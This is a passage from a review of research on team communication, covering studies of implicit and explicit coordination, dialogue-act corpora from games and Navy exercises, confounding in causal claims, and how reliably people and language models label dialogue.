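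Shah came closer to controlling the style in a second experiment, where people built similar structures with a robot. Eight people, chosen at random, commanded the robot step by step. Another eight worked with a robot that chose its own actions, and the partners told each other when they started and finished each one. People in the second group spent an average of 6 seconds idle, compared with 44 in the first. Their teams finished about 10 percent sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. The self-directed robot also planned its work to keep its partner busy, so these results can't be attributed to the exchange of updates alone.

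### A director and a searcher

Under some conditions, good teams may need more explicit talk. In *Team Communication as a Collaborative Process*, Gervits, Eberhard and Scheutz (2016) analysed ten pairs who had eight minutes to find and fill coloured boxes. A searcher walked through real rooms while a director with a partly inaccurate map spoke to the searcher over a headset. After five minutes, the director received another task to pass on, and a clock began counting down the last three minutes. The researchers labelled 2,712 utterances and split the pairs at the median score into an effective group (averaging 14.8 points out of 24) and an ineffective group (averaging 5.0).

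Effective directors made more "checks" than ineffective directors did, paraphrasing what their partner had said to confirm it. But searchers checked more in ineffective pairs than in effective ones. A director with a bad map has good reason to check, while a searcher who keeps checking may be getting unclear directions.

Gervits and colleagues found no support for the idea that effective teams come to communicate more implicitly. They had expected this to shorten utterances, but utterance length didn't differ between the groups. They argue that the task was too hard to do without explicit talk. Under time pressure, searchers made more acknowledgments and directors made fewer. The pressure always came in the last three minutes, together with an extra task, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the added work.

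Confirming an instruction doesn't help if the instruction is wrong. The new task was to put yellow blocks into pink boxes, but a director in the ineffective group told his searcher to put the blocks into "a yellow box". The searcher asked, "Into a yellow box?", the director confirmed it, and the searcher said "Okay". The pair had closed the loop and the searcher had understood the instruction, but they scored nothing on the new task.

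Friendship may explain much of the difference between the groups. Four of the five effective pairs already knew each other, compared with one of the five ineffective pairs. Across all ten, pairs who knew each other averaged 13.8 points and strangers averaged 6.0. Friends might check more skilfully, or they might work better together for reasons unrelated to checking. Comparing ten pairs sorted by score can't separate these explanations, but a study could do so by assigning friends and strangers evenly to both kinds of communication training.

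### When teams switch to explicit talk

More talk went with worse results in one study of fighter pilots in a simulator. In *What we got Here, is a Failure to Coordinate*, Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris studied sixteen F/A-18 pilots who flew in groups of four during normal training. They picked out 58 moments when one side launched a weapon at the other, and counted the radio messages about the tactical situation in the minute before each. The pilots and their ground controller sent an average of 21 such messages up the chain of command before shots that hit, and 37 before shots that missed. When the enemy fired at them, the averages were similar whether they survived (36) or lost an aircraft (38).

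During the debriefing, the pilots also rated how accurately they had understood the situation. Flights with lower ratings had exchanged more messages. Mansikka and colleagues conclude that flights prefer to coordinate implicitly and start talking when they lose their shared understanding of the fight, often too late to recover it. This plausibly explains why the messages increased. The link between low ratings and more messages is weaker evidence that talking is an ineffective way to coordinate, since pilots who were losing track of the fight had more to ask and explain, and might have done even worse in silence. The pilots also gave their ratings after seeing a replay, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

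Mansikka and colleagues define "explicit" more broadly than the block search study did, counting any radio message about the situation, even one that nobody requested. Butchibabu would therefore class Ana's unasked report about the tank as implicit coordination, while Mansikka and colleagues would class it as explicit. Both studies favour implicit coordination, but good teams volunteered more information in Butchibabu's study and said less in Mansikka's. Combining the two findings into a rule for teams would produce contradictory advice.

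*Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) follows coordination as it changes within a session. The study recorded nine four-person student teams at the beginning and end of an eight-week course on resuscitating patients. Coders used 14 labels, seven or eight of them for explicit coordination, and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Explicit coordination includes instructions, questions, answers and acknowledgments, while implicit coordination includes monitoring teammates and giving information unasked.

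They then calculated the entropy of the labels in a moving window of about 20 to 26 labels along each transcript, using −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each label's share of the window. Entropy is low when a few labels dominate and high when many are about equally common. David and colleagues treat a peak in entropy as a change from one pattern of coordination to another. Teams with higher instructor ratings had proportionally more peaks, both before and after the course. After the course, they also spent more time in orderly phases.

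The analysis measures "order" partly by entropy, which depends on how often each label occurs in the window, not on the sequence of labels. Thirteen instructions that each get an immediate acknowledgment have the same entropy as thirteen instructions in a row followed by thirteen acknowledgments, even though the second team would be coordinating badly. The study also classed a phase as disorderly if it was shorter than average, whatever its entropy.

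In orderly phases, acknowledgments were the most prominent act in the lower-rated teams, at 17 percent of their talk. In disorderly phases, their share fell to 3 percent and instructions fell below 5 percent, while the higher-rated teams kept up both. A high overall count of acknowledgments would therefore not have identified the better teams. With only four higher-rated teams and five lower-rated ones, one or two unusual teams could have produced the difference between the groups.

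## Recorded human teams: which acts go with good results

Shared collections of recorded talk, called corpora, let researchers look for patterns in more speech than most laboratory studies gather. In four recent corpora, researchers labelled the dialogue acts of teams cooking, searching for victims, defending a ship or solving puzzles. Three of the research groups compared the labels with ratings or scores for the whole team. The fourth looked at how the talk changed when players finished part of the task.

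### Cooking against the clock

*Task Proficiency-Aware Dialogue Analysis in a Real-Time Cooking Game Environment* (Nakae and Inaba, 2025) presents OverCookedChat, a corpus of 111 games in which two people run an on-screen kitchen. To fill an order, they fetch, chop, combine and cook the ingredients, then plate the dish before it overcooks and serve it. They lose points if an order runs out of time. Every game lasts 100 seconds, so good pairs can't have a higher message rate just because they finish early, as they could in Butchibabu's block search. The players made 3,412 utterances, or about one every three seconds.

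The 54 players first cooked alone, which gave each a skill score, and then played in four kitchens with a different partner each time. Four games each would make 108 games, so either some people played extra games or one of the figures is wrong. A language model gave each utterance one of 16 tags, and its tags agreed moderately with a human labeller's. Nakae and Inaba used regression to estimate how scores varied with the frequency of each act when the other acts stayed the same. Higher scores went with more informing (sharing facts about the task or one's own actions), more agreement and more thanks, while lower scores went with more suggestions and more apologies.

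The regression doesn't show whether saying "okay" goes with good results. It included seven of the 16 tags, and Nakae and Inaba removed backchannels, the tag that covers "uh-huh" and "okay", because they considered them passive. The seven also leave out the tag for accepting a proposal or request, and the tagset has no tag for commitments. "Agreement" here means sharing the partner's opinion, which doesn't commit the speaker to a task such as chopping a lettuce.

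Requests had no clear association with scores overall. More requests went with higher scores among the 40 pairs with the largest skill gap (a coefficient of 0.119), but with lower scores among pairs of two skilled players (−0.278). Nakae and Inaba suggest that explicit requests help when one player is much weaker, while experts who instruct each other disrupt work that each could do alone. Their breakdown by speaker only partly fits this explanation. If requests helped the unequal pairs because the expert was instructing the weaker player, the stronger player's requests should have had the larger coefficient. Instead, the coefficient was 0.132 for the stronger player's requests and 0.193 for the weaker player's, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level.

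The result for skilled pairs comes from only 23 games, about three for each act in the regression. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. Nakae and Inaba split 36 evenly matched pairs at their median skill, which should give two groups of about 18, but they report 23 skilled pairs and 17 unskilled ones, a total of 40.

The coefficients also seem to be mislabelled. Nakae and Inaba call them standardised, which would put both the acts and the scores in standard deviations and let a reader compare one act with another. But with 111 games, a standardised coefficient as small as the 0.059 for informing could be significant only if the seven acts explained more than 90 percent of the variation in scores. The coefficients make more sense as the change in score that goes with each extra utterance. In that case, they don't show which act matters most, because some acts are much more common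 than others.

Pairs who took more actions in the kitchen, not counting movement, also scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.42). Busy pairs have more to report and more reasons to thank each other, so informing and thanking may partly result from getting a lot done.

### Search and rescue

*MultiCAT* (Pyarelal, Culnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of labelled talk from three-person teams on a simulated search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. The teams had 15 minutes to find victims, treat them and move them to safety. Members had different abilities and information, and they spoke remotely. The corpus covers 25 teams, 49 missions and 11,024 utterances. Its labels cover dialogue acts, adjacency pairs, emotions, sentiment and closed-loop communication.

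The dialogue-act labels follow the meeting-recorder tagset, with two changes that affect how to read the counts. Coders agreed so poorly on whether an "okay" was an acceptance or an acknowledgment that Pyarelal and colleagues merged the two tags. The merged tag appears 1,858 times, but this count doesn't show how often someone agreed to do something. They also told coders to count players' commentary on what they were doing at that moment as commitment, so the tag covers this commentary as well as replies such as "yep on my way". This helps explain why the corpus has 1,201 commitments, about 27 per mission, when the academics in the recorded meetings made about six an hour.

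The game also recorded players' positions and actions, so it should be possible to check how many players who said they were on their way actually went. Pyarelal and colleagues mention these records as material for future research.

The teams had no training in closed-loop communication and rarely completed all three steps. Coders found 3,671 call-outs, 2,767 check-backs from listeners, and 386 closing confirmations, about one for every ten call-outs. Pyarelal and colleagues therefore designed their program for detecting closed loops to treat a loop as closed once the listener had checked back.

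They also tested whether the labels could predict a mission's score. For each of 33 missions, they fitted a model to the other 32 and measured its error on the one left out. The average error was 115 points with all the label types combined, 117 with dialogue acts alone, and 118 with the players' own ratings of their skill and experience. The error bars overlap, so the labels may predict scores no better than the self-ratings do.

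This was a weak test of dialogue acts because the model used only seven coarse counts, such as the numbers of plain statements and questions, and no counts of commands, commitments or rejections. It then reduced the seven counts to one number, the combination that varied most between missions. Most of these counts rise when a team talks more, so that number may largely measure how much the team talked. The comparison also leaves out the simplest baseline, guessing the average score every time, so we can't tell whether any of the models learned something useful.

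The error bars look doubtful. Pyarelal and colleagues list eight sets of predictors, from self-rated skill to everything combined, and the standard error falls steadily down the list from 17 points to 5. A standard error of 5 over 33 missions would mean that about two-thirds of the predictions missed by between 86 and 144 points and hardly any came close, which is implausible. The standard errors shrink almost exactly as they would if each row's errors had been pooled with those of all the rows above it. If that happened by mistake, the average errors are also running averages and would hide real differences between the sets. Pyarelal and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check this.

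Some teams in the experiment behind the corpus had an AI adviser. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that advice improved performance when it was based on objective data or got information to the right person at the right time, and that messages meant only to motivate the team worsened performance. The second result is hard to interpret because an adviser that encourages teams when they are falling behind would produce the same pattern even if its messages did no harm.

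### Following a command to its end

Georgila, Gordon and colleagues wrote a taxonomy specifically for team talk in *Studying Team Effectiveness via Dialogue Analysis* (2024). Most of their material comes from US Navy exercises in which six officers defend a simulated ship against attacking aircraft while talking over an intercom. The corpus has 85 dialogues of about 250 turns each. Experts rated each exercise from 1 to 5 on aspects of teamwork, and the researchers used 11 of these aspects.

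The taxonomy has 26 labels, which distinguish information someone volunteers from information given in answer to a request. It also has separate labels for a plain acknowledgment, an acknowledgment that repeats the message, a commitment to act, and a confirmation that someone has done the action.

A year later, *Can Dialogue Features Help Predict Team Performance?* (Georgila, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) added labels that track what happens to each command, suggestion or request. The coder numbers each one and gives the same number to every later utterance that responds to it. Some labels show whether the speaker only acknowledges the command or also commits to carrying it out. Others mark when someone starts the action, finishes it, or confirms that it is done.

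In one exchange, the tactical action officer suggests sending a query to an unidentified aircraft. The tactical information coordinator replies "I copy that", which the coder marks as an acknowledgment. The identification supervisor, who reports to the coordinator, then radios the aircraft to ask it to identify itself, and a few turns later confirms having issued the query. A researcher who checked only whether the coordinator acted on the suggestion would have recorded a failure, even though the supervisor carried it out.

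The same excerpt shows how much coders rely on context. Someone answers a command to contact another unit with "roger", and the coder marks the reply as a commitment. In standard radio usage, "roger" means only that the message arrived, while "wilco" means that the speaker will comply.

Of the four corpora, this one has the labels best suited to tracing what happened to a commitment. The labels cover only what people said over the intercom, so they miss any action that nobody mentioned. Georgila and colleagues also don't report how often crews carried out their commitments. They calculated the percentages of commands, suggestions and requests that crews resolved, but used them only to predict the experts' ratings.

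The 2024 paper compared the acts with the ratings in 16 dialogues from one scenario. Crews that gave more commands had higher ratings for stating priorities (a correlation of 0.54), and crews that made more suggestions had higher ratings for complete reports (0.55). Crews that volunteered more information had lower ratings for seeking information from multiple sources (−0.58), perhaps because they had less need to request information that others had already offered.

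More surprisingly, volunteering information did not correlate significantly with the rating for passing information, even though the experts gave that rating for anticipating what a teammate needs and supplying it unasked. With only 16 dialogues, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The two measures also differ, because the experts judged whether a teammate needed the information, whereas the label covers anything a speaker volunteers.

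Chance could account for many of the correlations in this study. The 26 acts and six general measures, such as the number of speakers, make 32 features, each tested against 11 ratings, for 352 tests in total. If no feature were related to any rating, about 18 tests would still pass the 5 percent threshold. With the human labels, 15 passed, though the comparison is rough because the tests overlap. Georgila and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests. The most consistent feature was the number of speakers, not a dialogue act. Exercises with more speakers had higher ratings on five of the 11 scales.

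The paper also reports much stronger correlations for Army squads, including 0.97 between repeating messages back and the team development rating, but that analysis used four dialogues. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level, yet the paper marks 0.71 as significant. The stated significance levels fit eight data points, so the calculation may have counted each dialogue twice.

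In the 2025 paper, the researchers tried to predict the Navy ratings from the dialogue features. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) for six of the 11 ratings, using the best of six models for each.

| Rating | Best model | Always guessing 3 | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Brevity | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Passing information | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
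| Situation updates | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Proper phraseology | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Stating priorities | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Georgila and colleagues emphasise that their best models beat a constant guess of 3, but that guess is easy to beat when the average rating is well above 3, as it is for phraseology. The last column is a fairer comparison, because guessing the average would give an error of about one standard deviation. By that standard, the gain for phraseology nearly disappears. The gain for error correction looks large, but the other five models had errors between 0.80 and 0.90, so the one good result may be luck.

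Only eight dialogues had labels for opening and resolving commands. Adding these labels reduced the lowest error for the rating of passing information from 0.66 to 0.61 and brought similarly small gains on three other ratings, but it didn't help with most ratings.

Even accurate predictions would be of limited use for judging how well a crew did its job, because ratings such as brevity and clarity measure the talk itself, and a crew could score well on them and still lose the ship.

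### Talk around a solved puzzle

*Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines when players use each act. The researchers recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing Portal 2, a game in which two players solve physical puzzles by creating linked doorways on walls and floors. The players sat in separate rooms, talked over a voice call and decided for themselves who would do what. The resulting Portal Dialogue Corpus contains 11.5 hours of play and about 24,500 utterances.

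The researchers adapted their taxonomy from DAMSL and gave commitments, acknowledgments, rejections and reports of completion separate labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the full corpus, though it agreed only weakly with human coders on these acts. The researchers recorded when each pair completed the steps needed to solve a puzzle, and grouped these steps into larger tasks. They compared the talk in the 50 seconds before and after the pair completed each task.

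In the five hardest tasks, which took over two minutes on average, the players' talk shifted abruptly at completion from planning toward reporting and celebrating. Directives such as "step on the box" fell by 56 percent, and offers and suggested options fell by 38 percent. Confirmations such as "Cube acquired" rose by 83 percent, and laughter, cheering and other expressions of emotion rose by 88 percent.

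The rise in confirmations fits joint intention theory, which predicts that people will report changes in a shared goal's status. The support is modest because the confirmation label is defined to include reports of completion, which can hardly come earlier.

Changes around the five easiest tasks were smaller. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that planning talk and progress reports emerge most strongly when a task needs sustained joint effort. That is plausible, but the easy tasks took only three seconds on average, so most of the talk in a 50-second window was probably about something else. That would make any change at completion harder to detect.

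The researchers did not test whether pairs who used more of any dialogue act solved puzzles faster. They found that pairs ranked higher for speed when at least one player had played the game before. A study linking talk to speed would need to account for that experience.

### Comparing the four

Put side by side, the results don't add up to a list of good and bad acts.

| Act | Cooking game | Search and rescue | Navy exercises | Portal 2 |
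|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered information or status report | Higher scores | No separate test | Lower ratings for seeking sources | Confirmations rise after hard tasks |
| Request or command | Higher scores in unequal pairs, lower in skilled pairs | No separate test | Commands: higher ratings for stating priorities | Falls after hard tasks |
| Suggestion | Lower scores | No separate test | Higher ratings for complete reports | Falls after hard tasks |
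| Acknowledgment | Not in the regression | Same tag as acceptance | Repeating back: lower ratings for seeking sources | No before-and-after figure |
| Commitment | No tag | Broad tag, no separate test | No significant correlation | No before-and-after figure |

The results disagree partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Suggestions went with low cooking scores in the kitchen and with high expert ratings for complete reports on the ship. The studies also label acts differently. "Inform" in the kitchen includes telling a partner about one's own actions, while the Navy taxonomy has separate labels for saying that one will do something and for confirming that one has done it.

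The last row is the most important for judging the value of a promise. Among studies of these corpora, only the Navy comparison reports whether teams that make more commitments do better, and it found no significant correlation in 16 dialogues. None of the papers reports how often people kept their commitments.

Bigger corpora would help with the small samples. *TIDES* (2026), for example, follows small teams over time and uses a language model to label more than 70,000 utterances with 15 types of interaction. But a bigger corpus would not show whether an act helped a team or was a response to how the team was doing.

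### Why an apology goes with a bad score

Apologies in the cooking game are the clearest case of an act that goes with low scores without causing them. A player burns a dish, which loses the pair time and points, and then apologises. The pair would have lost the same time and points without the apology.

Suggestions may be a result of slow progress rather than its cause, because players are more likely to propose something new when the current plan isn't working. Suppose two pairs each make two suggestions a minute while stuck and none once they have found a solution. If one pair is stuck for one minute and the other for four, the first makes two suggestions and the second makes eight. A count would link suggestions to slow progress even if every suggestion had helped. Nakae and Inaba read suggestions and apologies as signs of trouble, and the drop in offers after a hard Portal task fits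 that reading. The same caution applies to thanks, which usually come after someone has been helpful. Nakae and Inaba nevertheless recommend designing dialogue systems to express thanks and agreement frequently.

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes the general problem using a crisis counselling service. A friendly client with a manageable problem makes it easier for a counsellor both to be positive and to get a good result. Counsellors who use more positive language may therefore have more clients whose mood improves, even if the language doesn't help. In the paper's data, simple comparisons often overestimated the effect of a counsellor's behaviour.

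Researchers can rule out some of these explanations with recordings they already have. In the cooking game, they could match the talk to the record of actions and find every stall, such as ten seconds in which no dish moved forward. They could then compare stalls where someone made a suggestion with equally long stalls where nobody did. This would account for people making more suggestions when they are stuck. It wouldn't account for differences the record doesn't show, such as a player already knowing what to do and seeing no need to say it.

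Zhang and colleagues propose another approach, measuring a person's habits in some conversations and their results in others. The cooking corpus suits this because players changed partners. A researcher could count a player's suggestions in three games and compare that habit with the score in the fourth, where the partner is new. Trouble in the fourth game can't have caused suggestions in the other three. The analysis would still need to adjust for each player's solo score, because a clumsy player will apologise and lose points with every partner. With 54 players, the answer would be imprecise, and it would help more with choosing teammates than with training them. A player who often makes suggestions may be a good partner for other reasons, so telling someone else to make more suggestions might not have the same effect.

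An experiment gives firmer evidence, but only about what the researcher assigns at random. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot set up to be rude. A therapist calms the conversation down and an internet troll escalates it, so their conversations differ greatly even though both were assigned the same chatbot. Researchers can still measure the effect of assigning people to the rude chatbot rather than a polite one. But if they compare people by how rude their conversations became, the original problem returns, because people's personalities helped produce the rudeness.

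If a researcher randomly tells half the pairs to make suggestions freely, the difference in scores between the two groups measures the effect of the instruction but not of each suggestion, since skilled pairs may never get stuck and may ignore the instruction.

To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researcher has to control one of the partners, who could be a trained actor or a program. Each time the pair stalls, this partner would randomly either make a prepared suggestion or say nothing, and the researcher would compare how quickly the pair gets going again. Because the choice is random, whatever caused the stall would be equally likely in both cases. Early suggestions may change which stalls happen later, so the comparison should cover only a short period after each choice. The controlled partner would also have to avoid giving the same hint in some other way when it is supposed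 to say nothing. The result would apply only to that kind of suggestion from that kind of partner.

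## How reliably people and language models assign the labels

Counts of suggestions or commitments depend on how coders label the dialogue. If one coder finds 40 commitments in a transcript and another finds 25, a link between commitments and team scores may depend on who did the coding. To check whether coders agree, researchers have two people label the same sample independently and usually report Cohen's kappa.

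### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two coders read 100 replies of "okay" and mark each one as an acceptance or an acknowledgment.

| | Coder B: acceptance | Coder B: acknowledgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: acceptance | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder A: acknowledgment | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 replies, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.70. But two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would also agree quite often. Both would say "acceptance" 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 of the time and "acknowledgment" 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of the time, which makes the chance agreement, *p*ₑ, 0.54. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

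κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

Papers often call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". These terms are conventions and don't show whether the labels are good enough for a particular use.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare acts. Suppose two coders each label 5 out of 100 messages as commitments, but only 2 messages get that label from both. The coders agree on 94 messages, but kappa is only 0.37 because they disagree on six of the eight messages that either labeled a commitment. A single kappa for a whole tagset can hide the same problem, since it mostly reflects the common labels.

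### How well people agree

For the search-and-rescue recordings in MultiCAT, Pyarelal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 on the general tags and 0.64 on the closed-loop labels. The paper gives no kappa for the specific tags, which include commitments and acceptances. It also gives none for the links between utterances, so readers cannot tell how reliably the coders identified which request an "okay" answered. After a training phase, only one coder labelled each transcript, so the finished corpus has no disagreements to examine.

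Four people labelled 176 utterances from the Portal corpus, first from the transcript and then again with the audio and the game video. On the layer that contains task acts such as directives and commitments, their average kappa was 0.58 the first time and 0.56 the second. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the extra material leaves more room for interpretation. The comparison is weak because the same people labelled the same utterances twice and may have stuck to their first answers. Still, it suggests that better recordings alone won't fix the disagreement.

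The Navy scheme that follows each command to its end is closer to what a study of kept promises needs. Three coders tested it on one dialogue, and Georgila and colleagues report their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.73 for labels that mark the start of a command, suggestion or request. It was 0.56 for labels that mark what became of it, including the distinction between acknowledging a command and committing to carry it out. Raw agreement on those later labels was 83 percent, but that figure isn't corrected for chance.

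### What the merged "okay" hides

Pyarelal and colleagues' decision to merge acceptance and acknowledgment was reasonable, given how poorly their coders agreed. Forcing coders to choose between the two labels would have produced separate counts that looked precise but that another pair of coders could not reproduce. Some speakers may not have decided themselves whether they were accepting what they heard or only acknowledging it.

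With the merged tag, though, estimates of how often people keep their commitments can vary widely. Suppose players answer 100 requests with "okay" and carry out 60 of them. If every okay was an acceptance, they kept 60 percent of their commitments. If 30 of the okays meant only "I heard you", and no action followed those 30, they accepted 70 requests and carried out 60 of those, or 86 percent. A researcher could narrow the range by having several people label only the okays that answer requests, with the option of marking a case as unclear.

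Finer labels can at least be defined. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Team Collaborative Dialogue* (Perera, Johnson and Wilber, 2023) sets out 55 dialogue acts in a study of eight researchers and programmers who shared a Slack channel for six months. The scheme separates acknowledging receipt ("I see it now") from accepting ("Will do"), and both from claiming a task nobody assigned ("I'll start working on that"). It also has a label for reporting that one has tested a colleague's work.

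But Perera and colleagues report no agreement figures, and a single annotator labeled their 4,035 sentences. They also had too few examples to train a tagger on all 55 labels, so they cut the set to 18. The smaller set again loses the distinction, because it counts a programmer's "ill check" simply as an acknowledgment.

### How well language models agree with people

Hand-labelling is slow, so many researchers now have a language model label the whole corpus and compare its labels with people's on a small sample. Tomlin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, as did *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026), a study of how people regulate their work while solving problems together. Nakae and Inaba used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the cooking game.

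Two later studies tried newer models. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DigitalCoach*, labelled sessions in which experts taught novices to use software such as Excel and Blender. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DeliChess*, labelled 7,667 chat messages from groups discussing chess puzzles. The table gives their kappas.

| Study | Model | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
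| Tomlin and colleagues (task acts) | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| *Bridging Talk and Thought* | GPT-4o | 0.72–0.85 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Nakae and Inaba | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only one person | 0.604 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.715 | 0.514 |

GPT-4o has both the worst result and one of the best, so the labels and material seem to matter at least as much as the model's age. When people often disagree about the labels, a model is unlikely to agree with all of them. This makes Nakae and Inaba's figure hard to interpret. They compared Gemini with one crowdworker on 201 utterances, many as short as "Lettuce", and a second person might have agreed with that crowdworker no more often than Gemini did.

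Before training, the chess study's twelve annotators had an average kappa of 0.554 against the reference labels, so Gemini performed about as well as people who had read the guidelines but hadn't practised. The guidelines count a message as hedged if it contains a marker such as "maybe" or "I think". People agreed almost perfectly on which messages were hedged (0.923), but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.522. Gemini also found only 0.6 percent of the messages that people had marked as harmful to the discussion, which was a rare label.

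Broader categories raise agreement. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a language model and one of the researchers agreed at 0.53 on 51 fine-grained acts and at 0.88 on five broad ones. One of the five covers commitments of every kind, which may be enough for counting promises but wouldn't separate a firm promise from a conditional offer. The sample was only 85 sentences, so it may have contained very few commitments.

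A language model can sometimes reach a good kappa with little work on its instructions. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given only the researchers' codebook, reached a kappa of 0.77 when labelling students' behaviour in chats with a tutoring bot. After 21 rounds of revising the instructions, it reached 0.78.

Taggers trained on team talk perform worse. Many papers score them with F1, which combines precision (of the messages given a label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the messages that should have the label, the share that were given it). Pyarelal and colleagues' program for detecting closed loops scored 0.79 on call-outs but only 0.43 on check-backs, the replies that show a listener has understood. Its accuracy on check-backs was 76 percent, but most replies are not check-backs, so a program that never applied the label would still be right most of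 the time.

GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on Navy dialogues, had an F1 of 0.84 with each utterance weighted equally and 0.75 with each label weighted equally. The 0.75 is probably too high. An average F1 can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall if all three cover the same labels, and that midpoint is 0.72 here. The F1 average may leave out labels that the model never got right.

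That tagger also labeled each utterance without the preceding ones as input, so it could not distinguish a "roger" that accepts a command from one that acknowledges a report. Perera and colleagues gave their tagger up to ten lines of chat at a time, starting afresh after any gap of an hour, but this raised accuracy only from 58 to 61 percent. They also warn that a tagger that has learned from context that answers follow questions may label an utterance as an answer when the team failed to give one.

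### Consistency is not validity

A labeller is consistent if it gives the same answer each time, and its labels are valid if they identify what the researcher means by them. A tagger that marked every "okay" as a commitment would be consistent but often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the cooking dialogues five times, and the runs agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.81, well above Gemini's agreement with the crowdworker (0.604). Nakae and Inaba took a majority vote over the five runs, which could remove random errors but not a mistake that Gemini made every time.

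Two models can also agree on a label and both be wrong. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used GPT-4o Mini to label messages between language-model agents, then repeated the labelling with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. The two models' labels for acknowledgments agreed with a kappa of 0.81. This check makes it less likely that GPT-4o Mini's labels were biased towards a related model, but both models may be wrong in the same way about what counts as an acknowledgment.

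Some taggers label the same utterance differently when run again. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents playing the game *Among Us*, chose Gemini because it matched human coders on 72 percent of 50 utterances, as often as the coders matched each other. The researchers then ran Gemini three times on 34,882 utterances. All three runs gave the same label in only 40.9 percent of cases, and two of the three agreed in another 58.8 percent. Any two runs therefore agreed about 60 percent of the time on average, less often than Gemini had matched people in the small sample, though the paper describes the variation as minor.

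*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough check. Its participants were 250 people who could ask an AI assistant for help with Connect Four or Othello puzzles. Three models from different companies labelled each message, and an act counted if at least two marked it. On 60 messages, the agreement between this panel and one of the researchers was 0.767.

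Li and colleagues then had one team member label another 150 messages without seeing the panel's answers. Kappa with the panel was 0.94 for requests for a solution but 0.62 for thinking aloud, the act most closely linked to their main result. The coder's idea of what counted as thinking aloud had shifted partway through, so the coder relabelled the first 65 messages. The old and new labels agreed at only 0.40 for thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 or more for every other act. The three models were more consistent, having agreed with each other at 0.75 or better on thinking aloud, but this doesn't establish that their labels were correct.

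The panel's results also provide little evidence about commitments, because its label for acknowledgments covers both "Thank you" and "I will go with it!", and only the second announces an action.

### How a tagger can create a difference

Mislabelling does the most damage when it affects one group more than another. Suppose a researcher compares how often people and AI teammates make commitments, and 10 percent of each group's messages are in fact commitments. The tagger wrongly marks 5 percent of all other messages as commitments. People often phrase their commitments vaguely or tersely, so the tagger catches only 60 percent of them. It catches 90 percent of the AI's, which are worded like "I will close valve four now".

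| | True commitments caught | Other messages wrongly marked | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% × 0.60 = 6% | 90% × 0.05 = 4.5% | 10.5% |
| AI | 10% × 0.90 = 9% | 90% × 0.05 = 4.5% | 13.5% |

The AI appears to make nearly 30 percent more commitments than people, although there is no real difference. A larger corpus would only make the false result more statistically convincing. An overall kappa wouldn't show the problem either. On an equal mix of messages from people and the AI, the tagger's kappa would be 0.64, which most researchers would call substantial, but calculated separately it would be 0.54 for people and 0.74 for the AI.

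These error rates are invented, but real taggers also miscount. Li and colleagues' panel found 19 questions about rules or concepts, while the human coder found 32. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) labels the steps that agents take as they work. A model marked planning in 22 of 56 steps, and a person marked it in 11.

This risk applies to Chen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI coaches. They report the tagger's agreement with annotators on sessions between humans, but its error rate may differ on the AI coaches' longer sentences. Every AI coach they tested gave instructions in more than 53 percent of its turns, compared with 26 percent for people, and that gap is probably too large for mislabelling to explain. The gap in questions is much smaller (below 6 percent for most of the AI coaches and 8 percent for people), so a modest difference in error rates could produce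 it.

### Checking and correcting the counts

The basic remedy is to have human coders label a random sample from each condition, so that the researcher can measure the tagger's errors separately for human and AI messages. The coders shouldn't know which speaker was the AI, though its wording will sometimes reveal this.

With those error rates, the researcher can correct the counts. Let *t* be the true share of commitments, *s* the share of true commitments that the tagger catches, and *f* the share of other messages that it wrongly marks. The reported share *r* is then *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), which rearranges to:

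*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10 for people and (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10 for the AI, which removes the false difference between them.

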